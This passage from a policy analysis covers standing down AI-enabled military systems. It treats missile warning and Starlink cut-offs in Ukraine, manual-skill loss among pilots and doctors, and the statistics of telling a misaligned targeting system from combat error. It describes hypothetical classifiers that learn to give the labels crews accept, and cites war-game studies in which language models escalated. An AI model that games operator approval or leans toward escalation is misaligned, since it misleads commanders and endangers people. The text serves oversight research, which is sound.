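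Nineteen months later Ukraine was still vulnerable to the same threat. In October 2026 Zelensky confirmed that Washington had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine stopped attacking Russian oil refineries, according to NV's *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing* (2026). He said on October 13 that the US had not yet carried out the threat, but that night he reported a second ballistic missile attack on Kyiv without an early warning from Ukraine's partners.

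Accounts of the missing warnings conflict. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, reported that some Ukrainian officials said the US seemed to have stopped sharing some important intelligence. DeCamp (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine’s Backers Didn’t Provide Early Warning on Russian Missile Launch*, reported that other Ukrainian officials said the US was still sharing intelligence and that it and other NATO countries had missed launches before. Katola (2026), in *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves*, reported that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied any pause and pointed to a software problem in Ukraine's own warning system. A user who receives no warning may not be able to tell quickly whether a political decision or a software fault is the cause.

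On the night of October 18, the US did not warn Ukraine of a first wave of missiles at about 11 p.m. but did warn it of a second at 3 a.m. Ukraine has its own radars and sources of information on launches, but it can detect fast ballistic missiles only as they approach. For the first wave, its air force raised the alarm about one minute before the missiles appeared, too late for sirens to alert everyone, according to h.ua's *Дві хвилі балістичних ударів по Україні в ніч на 19 жовтня* (2026). Ukrainian and American experts began a joint investigation. On October 20, Zelensky said the warnings were back, according to Murdoch's *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine* (2026).

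Ukraine had not found another source of early warning of ballistic missiles. Its plans for European alternatives to Starlink and American air defenses were still only at the discussion stage, according to Euronews' *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026).

### Russia's Starlink terminals, then Ukraine's

Russian forces had used Starlink without authorization for communications at fixed positions since at least 2023. In December 2025 they began using it to guide drones on a large scale, according to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026). The satellite link let a pilot far from the front watch live video and steer a drone after a moving vehicle. Meduza reports that Rubikon, a special Russian drone unit, used such drones against traffic on the highway between Pokrovsk and Dnipro, the Ukrainian army's main supply route in the western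 Donbas. On January 26, 2026, a Starlink-controlled drone circled over Kyiv for several hours.

Ukraine and SpaceX responded with two controls. The first is a whitelist, in force since February 2. SpaceX blocks service in Ukraine to any terminal that isn't on Ukraine's list of approved terminals. Civilians register at post offices and government service centers, while businesses and the military have separate channels. The second cuts off any terminal that moves faster than about 70 km/h, which stops most drones from using an ordinary account. Ukrainian military units got accounts without that limit through Starshield, SpaceX's secure service for governments.

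Russia then found a way around the whitelist. Khimich reports that a Russian agent registered more than 1,000 terminals. He thinks the problem has no complete technical solution, because when millions of civilians can buy a service, an enemy can buy it too by posing as one. If the agent registered the terminals as civilian, though, the speed limit should have prevented them from connecting a fast drone, while still letting them connect a Russian command post. The workaround may therefore have restored much of Russia's battlefield communication but not its new drone tactic.

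The whitelist was still in force in late October, almost nine months after it began, but the block was incomplete for at least part of that time. Russia's effort to get terminals registered suggests that its forces missed Starlink and had no equally good replacement. It doesn't show how many attacks they canceled or how much ground they lost. Russian losses after February 2 would be hard to attribute to the block, for the same reasons as in Kursk.

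According to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), Ukrainian drones began losing their connections on October 14, and at least three units reported regularly losing connection at 75 km/h, close to the speed limit for ordinary accounts. It looks as if some military terminals had temporarily lost their exemption from that limit, so the control that had protected Ukraine's access now disrupted it. Kirill Lyukov of the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that supports the army, suspected American political pressure but did not rule out a software glitch.

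Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for limiting Ukraine's Starshield service, so a Ukrainian commander who wanted it back could not be sure whom to persuade. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who say the order came from within the White House. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network* attributes the decision to Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. Musk said that the US military and the president decide Starshield's limits, while Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied ordering the change, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Starshield Is “Back” in Ukraine After Reported Service Limits* (2026).

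Germany reportedly pays for Ukraine's Starshield contract, which runs through April 2027, but this funding has not given Europe control over the service. The Pentagon worries about a similar lack of control over its AI vendors, though it has far more power over an American company than Ukraine does.

The limits caused several Ukrainian operations to fail. But a drone battalion of Ukraine's 59th Brigade told Militarnyi that the situation was under control. The battalion had expected such a day and knew of systems that did not need Starlink. *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* (Hallas, 2026) reports that SpaceX's service was working again by October 24. Units with an alternative ready could get through those ten days, but building an alternative to American missile warning would take much longer.

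### From a lost week to a planned stand-down

These cut-offs help estimate how much better a military does with a working service than with its fallback. They provide almost no evidence of how much harm an unsound service would do, because Ukraine trusted the intelligence it lost. If American coordinates had been systematically wrong, losing them for a week might have helped Ukraine.

Losing data also differs from losing the AI that processes it. In March 2025 Ukraine still had its analysts and software, but many of the satellite images were missing. Without Griselda, analysts would still have the intercepts and could work through them more slowly. The March pause may therefore have done more harm than standing down AI that sorts intelligence would. It is a poor guide to the effects of standing down terminal guidance, which extra staff could not replace.

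The pause was also worse than a planned stand-down in some ways. Ukraine had no time to buy images in advance, train crews or choose a quiet week for it. Ratcliffe announced the pause on television, so Russia learned of it at once. A government that stood down its own system could prepare for months and keep the date secret.

But a week is too short to show much of the harm. If 5% of the targets an army knows about moved each day (an invented figure), the army would still know where 70% of them were after a week without new images, but fewer than 5% after two months. Ukraine's soldiers also had reason to expect the intelligence back soon, and Russia had little time to move its depots forward or change its plans. In a longer cutoff, Russia could do both, and Ukraine's old images would lose most of their value.

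Substitutes would offset some of the harm of a long stand-down, since a state that knows it must manage without a service for a year has time and a strong reason to replace it. Ukraine's experience between March 2025 and October 2026 suggests that the results would be uneven. Some drone units had prepared to fly without Starlink, but the country had only about a minute's notice of ballistic missiles when American warning failed. A government planning a long stand-down would have to work out, for each function, whether a replacement could be ready before the old information became outdated.

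## The people and skills needed to return to manual operation

A military that stands down an AI-enabled system has to give the work back to people. It may have too few of them, and those it has may never have learned to do the work by hand or may have lost the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a review of how doctors work with AI, calls the failure to develop a skill "never-skilling" and the erosion of an existing one "deskilling". An operator who is merely out of practice may need a few sessions in a simulator, while one who never learned needs a course. If posts are empty, the military has to find people before it can train them.

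### How many people the work takes

The number of people a targeting staff needs each day is

targets per day × staff-hours per target ÷ hours per shift

Suppose a headquarters handles 300 targets a day, a little below the average in the US campaign against Iran. Suppose also that each target takes half an hour of staff time with the software and six hours without it (both times are invented). On 12-hour shifts, the headquarters would need 13 people with the software and 150 without it.

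If the headquarters still has only 13 people when the software is switched off, they can work a total of 156 hours a day, which is enough for 26 targets. In a campaign against factories, the commander could choose the 26 that matter most and leave the rest for later, but an air-defense crew can't put off the drones it has no time for. The formula also assumes the work is spread evenly over the shift. If the same work all arrived within two hours, the headquarters would need 900 people on duty.

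The best-known real comparison of staffing with and without Maven involves the 18th Airborne Corps, an American headquarters that deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with Maven and about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Taken literally, these figures mean that the same work took about a hundred times as many people without Maven.

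Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The report does not say by what measure the two cells matched, such as targets per hour, time per target or accuracy, and it cites no source for the 2003 staff. The corps also achieved its result in exercises, which build up from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

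The two headcounts probably cover different people as well. The phrase "benefitted from" suggests that the 2,000 included staff who supported the cell from outside. The count of 20 seems to leave out the contractors' engineers who worked alongside the soldiers, and at least 21 companies helped build the software. The true ratio is probably well below a hundred to one.

Data gathering once took up 97% of analysts' time. If the software removed all of it and nothing else, one analyst could do the work of 33. The tenfold gain in targeting speed that the intelligence official credited to computer vision implies a smaller saving. A cell of 20 that lost Maven would then need about 200 people on the lowest of these figures, 670 on the middle one and 2,000 on the highest. The range is rough because the three figures measure different things, but even on the lowest, the cell would need 180 more people.

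Extra people would not restore everything lost by standing down an AI-enabled system. Probasco writes that without Maven, the staffs who coordinate Army fire have no easy access to images from commercial and military satellites. Extra analysts would still need someone to send them those images.

### Why the freed staff do not come back

Ukraine has been short of soldiers for much of the war, and in April 2024 it lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25. An army in that position has a strong reason to automate any job that software can do and to immediately reassign the people this frees. An analyst whose work Griselda has taken over is unlikely to wait in reserve in case Griselda fails. Bringing that analyst back later would leave a gap in the analyst's new unit, and some former analysts will have been killed or wounded.

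Many automated jobs had no staff for automation to free. Replacing Zvook's acoustic classifier with nearly 280 listeners on every shift would take about 560 people, working two 12-hour shifts with no days off. They would cover only the small part of Ukraine that Zvook covered in early 2025, and covering the whole country would take nearly 17,000. Ukraine did not move that many listeners to other work when it installed the microphones, because it could never have staffed such a service.

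The shortage is less severe where civilians can help. Users of the ePPO app, for example, already report drones and missiles by phone. If Ukraine stopped trusting the app's software, the reports could still reach air-defense officers, who would have to plot the flight paths by hand. That might work for a few slow drones but would probably fail in a raid of several hundred.

American headquarters face less pressure from casualties, but they also lack posts for the people manual targeting would need. The 18th Airborne Corps does not have 1,980 former targeting staff to call on, and an army that has told its legislature that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 would find it hard to justify paying the other 1,980 to stand by.

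### What crews don't learn by supervising

Even a fully staffed manual fallback needs people who know the work, and supervising an automated system teaches them little of it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot air defense system for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's study of Patriot crews after they shot down allied aircraft in 2003. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one, and that the Army had not prepared its soldiers to supervise.

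Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, explain the difficulty by dividing an operator's work into three levels: routine action that needs no thought, such as entering a command; following known rules; and reasoning about situations that no rule covers. Automation takes over most of the routine action and much of the rule-following, and leaves the operator with the reasoning.

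An operator needs a mental model of how the system turns radar data into a label and a recommendation to reason well about a strange track on the screen. Hawley and colleagues conclude that effective supervision takes a skilled operator with fairly continuous, meaningful involvement in the work. Automatic operation takes away the practice that would build that skill and leaves the operator watching a quiet display. An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Even motivated people monitor a quiet display badly after about half an hour.

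Before 2003, according to Hawley, the Army's Patriot training concentrated on certifying soldiers for the crew rotation and tested them on rote drills. Like the system's software, crews trained this way could not cope with situations outside their experience. Soldiers also moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley concluded that Patriot in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control.

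After 2003 the Army taught trainees to question the software's labels and added incidents like the shootdowns to their training. In 2017 Hawley still found the courses too short. He reported similar mistakes in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

Hawley's account is partly a memoir, and it gives no error rates for well-trained and poorly trained crews. But it is better evidence than an explanation he thought of afterwards, because he described the problem in an unpublished paper in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns. He says a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

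Better training would help a Patriot crew overrule the software, but it would do less to help them operate without it. A crew that understands how Patriot classifies tracks can identify aircraft manually and hold fire when a classification looks wrong, so the commander can restrict the system. But even an expert crew could not guide an interceptor to a ballistic missile by hand. Hawley accepts a high level of automation against mass missile attacks, and he warns that crews can also fail by trusting the machine too little.

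In a headquarters, the effects of never-skilling may take years to show. Hawley and colleagues quote psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1987 warning that automated industries may be "riding on the skills" of people who once did the work manually. The officer who led the 18th Airborne Corps' work on Maven was an experienced artilleryman, so he could judge the software's suggestions against what he already knew. Marines who join after manual reporting ends will have no such experience. If, for illustration, a fifth of the staff with manual experience left each year, about a third of them would remain after five years, and an exercise held in the first year would overstate how well the headquarters could return to manual operation in the fifth.

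Staff who learn on a faulty AI system could be less prepared for manual operation than beginners. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "mis-skilling" to mean learning a distorted skill by absorbing the AI's errors. If a model consistently ranked the wrong targets first, officers who trained on its rankings might keep making the same mistakes after the army switched it off.

### Measured losses among pilots

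The best measurements of fading skill come from airline pilots, because computers took over much of their work decades ago and researchers can safely turn those computers off in a simulator. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours. Most could still read the instruments and steer by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practiced with all the steering aids off.

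The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that follows the planned route, seven of the 16 misplaced the point for abandoning a landing by at least two nautical miles. Three went below the minimum altitude. Only one made no significant navigation error.

The researchers also made one altimeter give a wrong reading and disabled the warning that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. A crew that begins to distrust a military system could have the same trouble, because noticing a fault is easier than working out which source to believe.

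Casner and colleagues had no measurements of these pilots from before they relied on automation, so their results show weak skills but do not prove a decline. They describe an older experiment that gives some evidence of one. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' steering held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

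Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had 57 pilots, nearly all chosen at random, land by hand. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains strayed beyond the limits for keeping a license, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had over four times the flight hours but made only 3.4 landings in the previous month, while the first officers made 16.6.

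The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, which could explain some of the difference. *Flying the Needles* (2016) separated the effects of rank and route type by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both kinds of fleet. Route type was the strongest predictor of performance, and recent practice predicted it better than total experience did.

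Pilots may not realize how much manual flying skill they have lost. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline license on five basic maneuvers without automation. Haslbeck and colleagues note that the pilots in Gillen's research rated their skills higher than their flying justified. A commander therefore has reason to be wary when staff say they could work without automation.

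These results probably apply best to people who maintain an air picture or a command map, because they too have to remember where everything is and what should happen next. Steering an FPV drone, by contrast, is mostly a hand-eye skill, which fades slowly, so a unit that removed its guidance modules would probably lose more hits to jamming than to rusty pilots. All of these airline pilots had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Soldiers who start with the automated version have less manual skill to fall back on, and they have to recover it while tired and under fire.

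### Measured losses among doctors

Doctors who look for polyps in the bowel do work closer to that of an analyst searching video for a hidden tank. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The centers introduced software that marks possible polyps, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

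The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and Zhou points out that the patients before and after differed in ways the adjustments may not have captured. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall.

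A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy.

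Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone, which would make a stand-down easier for an army. But AI had not improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did few examinations in the last phase, so a modest loss is hard to rule out. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study.

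Even if AI caused the entire decline in the Polish study, the loss of skill is a much smaller problem than the shortage of people. Doctors whose detection rate had fallen by a fifth could still do the job. If analysts lost the same share of their skill, a headquarters might make up for it with about a quarter more analysts. The lowest estimate for replacing Maven was ten times as many.

### Forces that went back to manual work

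Militaries have revived manual skills when they saw a need. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars, then brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. The Missouri airmen showed that a unit with paper and preparation can keep operating for four days without networks or GPS. Some Pentagon staff went back to Excel when they lost access to an AI model in 2026.

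Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed when an algorithm became less accurate, in one instance because the weather had changed, and switched it off. This is good evidence that trained staff can detect a failing component and restrict it. The soldiers could do so because the rest of Maven kept working and they knew enough about targets to see that the results had got worse.

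These cases are evidence that militaries can return to manual work, but they are weaker evidence that a headquarters could do so while keeping up the pace of an AI-assisted campaign. A navigator with a sextant needs to fix one ship's position a few times a day, and a spreadsheet can replace a chatbot for many office tasks. Neither involves hundreds of targets a day. In most of these cases, people also already knew the manual method or had time to learn it before they needed it.

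### How long retraining takes

No military seems to have published a course for running a Maven-sized targeting operation by hand, so any estimate of the training time has to be based on related courses. US soldiers who operate Patriot's control station train for about 20 weeks after about ten weeks of basic training. In early 2023 the Army taught 65 Ukrainian soldiers to use Patriot in ten weeks at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. Many of them already had air defense experience, and they were preparing for a war already under way.

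| What the army lacks | Nearest yardstick | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Airline pilots' simulator sessions, four a year in the study by Haslbeck and colleagues | Days, repeated every few months |
| Knowledge of the manual work | Patriot courses of 10 to 20 weeks | Three to five months |
| People | Basic training followed by the 20-week course | Seven months, plus recruitment |

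The estimates in the lower two rows are probably too short for real expertise. Patriot courses teach soldiers to run an automated system, and Hawley thought them inadequate even for that. Medical training gives some idea of how much practice a search task can require. One study cited by Pedersen and colleagues found that trainees needed 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate. Learning the software is much quicker. The Army's course in building applications on Maven takes 40 hours.

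Instructors could also run short. If only the older officers on a headquarters staff can teach the manual method, sending them to a classroom takes them away from their wartime duties. At one class of 65 every ten weeks, training 180 more people for a targeting cell would take three classes, or 30 weeks.

This retraining cannot help a commander who wants to stand a system down immediately, but regular practice beforehand can stop existing skills from fading. A headquarters that worked by hand for one shift in 25 would give up 4% of its normal working time, and it could schedule those shifts on quiet days. The practice would also show how many staff-hours a target takes without the software, and so how many people the headquarters would need, although it would not supply the missing 180.

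## Telling a misaligned system from ordinary combat error

Returning to manual operation helps only if the software caused the mistake. If an enemy jammer caused it, a crew identifying aircraft without the software will see the same jammed screen and may do worse. A commander therefore needs to know why a system went wrong, but often has little evidence beyond the mistaken shot.

### Different causes, same mistake

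In the earlier example, the classifier at a battery guarding a power station labeled a friendly helicopter as hostile. At least six things could have caused that.

| Cause | How the helicopter ends up as hostile | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A weak echo makes it look like a drone | The same flight gets the right label on other nights |
| Jamming | Interference drowns out its IFF reply | Other radios nearby failed at the same moment |
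| Deception | A drone flies close behind it, and the software merges the two into one track | A second sensor shows two objects |
| Stale data | The battery has yesterday's list of safe flight routes | The date on the list |
| Haste | The software says "unknown" and a crew member enters "hostile" | A record of what the crew entered |
| Wrong aim | The model has learned to give the label crews usually accept, and they accept "hostile" for anything from the east | The label stays wrong on a clean recording, and similar errors recur on that side |

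A single mistaken shot can have several causes. In 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet, and investigators blamed factors including how the software classified targets, the firing rules and the battery's autonomous operation, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The jet was not broadcasting its IFF code, and the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States.

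Software can also work correctly and still contribute to a wrong strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's vision model detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said he and his two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and people mistook it for a threat.

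Observers often name a cause before investigators do. The school strike in Iran reportedly resulted from outdated intelligence. Two weeks after it, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributed the strike to Maven's recommendations. An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon has published no final conclusion, according to a commentary by Hudson.

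### The jets lost over Kuwait and near Hormuz

Three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait on March 2, 2026, early in the war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean a missile battery or a fighter. *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject* (Jennings, 2026) noted that day that neither country had said which Kuwaiti unit fired.

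Early rumors blamed a ground-based system such as Patriot. On March 5, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) still called a Kuwaiti Patriot the consensus explanation. It treated the incident as a warning about AI weapons, though it conceded that the cause might never be known.

The evidence soon pointed to a fighter instead. Ryan reports in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that, according to people familiar with preliminary information, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes an apparently genuine video of an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. The damage fits a small heat-seeking missile better than a Patriot.

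This account is probably right, but no official finding has confirmed it yet. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated it as fact in May. After Iranian state television aired an interview about the incident in June, Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) called it uncorroborated. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) attributes the losses to friendly fire without identifying who fired.

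If a pilot fired, the early commentary about AI concerned the wrong weapon, but why he fired is still unclear. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the pilot who fired to the wrong aircraft, and that he then saw what he expected to see. Another fighter pilot wondered whether the shooter had attacked an ally on purpose. In the June interview, Iranian pilots, who had an obvious interest in taking credit, said they had flown into Kuwait below 50 feet to bomb an American base and that their raid had confused the defenders.

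On December 4, 2026, the US lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Central Command's preliminary assessment was "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). A US official said that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), but it was unclear whether anything hit it (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The military has not said what weapon was involved or whether software mislabeled the F-16.

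The Pentagon also announced that it would replace "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" for every attack by friendly units on US or allied forces. The new term applies equally to errors caused by a tired pilot, a jammed transponder or a faulty classifier, although it sounds more like a diagnosis than the old one.

### How many engagements it takes to be sure

Investigators can tell little about the cause of a mistake from that mistake alone, so they look for patterns across many engagements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sound system makes a wrong engagement 1% of the time through ordinary combat error, that a misaligned one does so 3% of the time, and that the operators start with odds of 1 to 99 that their system is misaligned.

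After each engagement, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of misalignment by the probability of the result if the system is misaligned, divided by the probability of the same result if it is sound. A wrong engagement multiplies the odds by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and a correct one by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

After one wrong engagement, the odds that the system is misaligned are 3 to 99, so the probability is still only about 3%. About 54 correct engagements would bring it back to 1%.

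Suppose the operators want odds of 9 to 1, or 90% confidence, before they call the system misaligned. The evidence then has to multiply the original odds by 9 × 99 = 891. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply, and the natural logarithm of 891 is about 6.79. If the system really is misaligned, the average engagement adds

0.03 × ln(3) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

Dividing 6.79 by 0.0132 gives a little over 500 engagements, about 15 of them wrong.

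Luck makes a large difference. A misaligned system could easily make only 12 wrong engagements in its first 516, which would leave the probability of misalignment at about 15%. If it made 19, the probability would exceed 99.7%.

A commander may not need 90% confidence to stand a system down. In the earlier example, with 100 drones a night, the threshold was 11%. Reaching it from 1% would take about 190 engagements on average, with five or six of them wrong.

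The time this takes depends on the weapon. If 100 drones attacked each night, a region's defenses would have 500 engagements in five nights. Brookings reports only nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq that Patriot might have been expected to counter. At that rate, 500 engagements would take more than four and a half years.

The calculation also assumes that investigators find every error. If they find only a third, the required number rises to nearly 1,600.

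It also assumes that errors are independent, which the Kuwait incident shows can be a serious mistake. The former F/A-18 pilot found one accidental shot believable but not three. Three independent errors would multiply the odds of a wrong aim by 27, raising the probability from 1% to 21%. But if the pilot formed one mistaken belief about the whole formation and acted on it three times, the three shots count as one error, and the probability rises only to 3%. Software can repeat an error in the same way, for example when one outdated map entry produces ten bad targets.

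### What jamming does to the calculation

Now suppose Russian jamming raises an ordinary system's error rate from 1% to 3%. Suppose also that a misaligned system's rate stays at 3%, because the jamming hides the same faint tracks that the system was already ignoring. Both systems then err equally often, so neither a wrong engagement nor a correct one changes the odds that the system is misaligned. After 5,000 engagements, those odds would still be 1 to 99.

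If the operators didn't know about the jamming, they would keep multiplying by 3 after every error. On average they would reach 9 to 1 after the same 500 or so engagements and would call a sound system misaligned.

Even a small suspicion of jamming limits how much commanders can learn from counting errors. Suppose they see a one-in-ten chance that undetected jamming has affected the whole record. However many errors they count, a sound system under jamming would explain them just as well as a misaligned one. The record can therefore favor misalignment by at most ten to one. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, that raises the odds to no more than 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%, which is still below the 11% threshold. A commander who relied on the error count alone could keep a misaligned system on indefinitely.

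Jamming can make the difference harder to detect without hiding it completely. If it added two percentage points to both rates, the operators would need about 1,200 engagements to tell 3% from 5%.

They can do much better by looking at the conditions in which errors occur. The classifier that learned to suppress faint tracks in a crowded sky might err 1% of the time on quiet nights and 21% of the time in mass raids. If a tenth of its engagements were in mass raids, its overall error rate would still be 3%. But operators who suspected this fault and counted only mass raids would need 15 engagements on average to reach odds of 9 to 1.

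They would first have to think of the right pattern to look for. Russia might also jam most heavily during its mass raids, in which case a sound system's errors would cluster then too. An enemy that knew a state was close to losing trust in its system could try to provoke such errors, since a shutdown would help the enemy more than a few wrong shots.

### Civilian harm after Maven reached Somalia

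Real strike records are harder to interpret than these invented ones. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, has tried to compare strikes before and after the US military adopted AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven's vision models arrived at an American base there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures.

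| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, leaving 19 more deaths to explain. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time if the true shares were the same in both periods.

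The rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed, and his administration loosened both requirements. It let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even without AI.

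The Intercept co-published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The headline is less careful and could lead readers to blame the AI. The study found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which counts against claims that AI made these strikes safer but doesn't show that AI made them more dangerous.

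Even if Maven caused some of the extra deaths, it may have worked as its operators intended. They wanted to find more targets faster, and more strikes can kill more civilians without a higher error rate. A better test would compare Somalia with a similar campaign in which the military loosened its rules but did not use Maven. It would also require knowing which strikes Maven assisted.

The military itself may not know whether AI was used in a strike. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that machine learning helped identify targets for that night's strikes. A military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed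 killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that none examined the targeting technology.

### Advice that leans toward escalation

A wrong goal may be even harder to detect in a decision-support system. Suppose a language model recommends putting forces on higher alert during a border crisis. Sensible officers could recommend the same thing, so the advice looks reasonable even if the model is biased toward escalation in every crisis.

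Suppose good advisers would escalate in half of all ambiguous crises and the model does so in 60%. If the odds that the model is misaligned again start at 1 to 99, it would take about 340 crises to raise them to 9 to 1. No government will face that many in one war, but researchers can run 340 simulated ones quickly.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of this kind with five language models. In each game, eight copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some games started in peace, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes.

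That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed significantly when the scenario was altered.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play nuclear crisis games against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but escalated much further in games with one.

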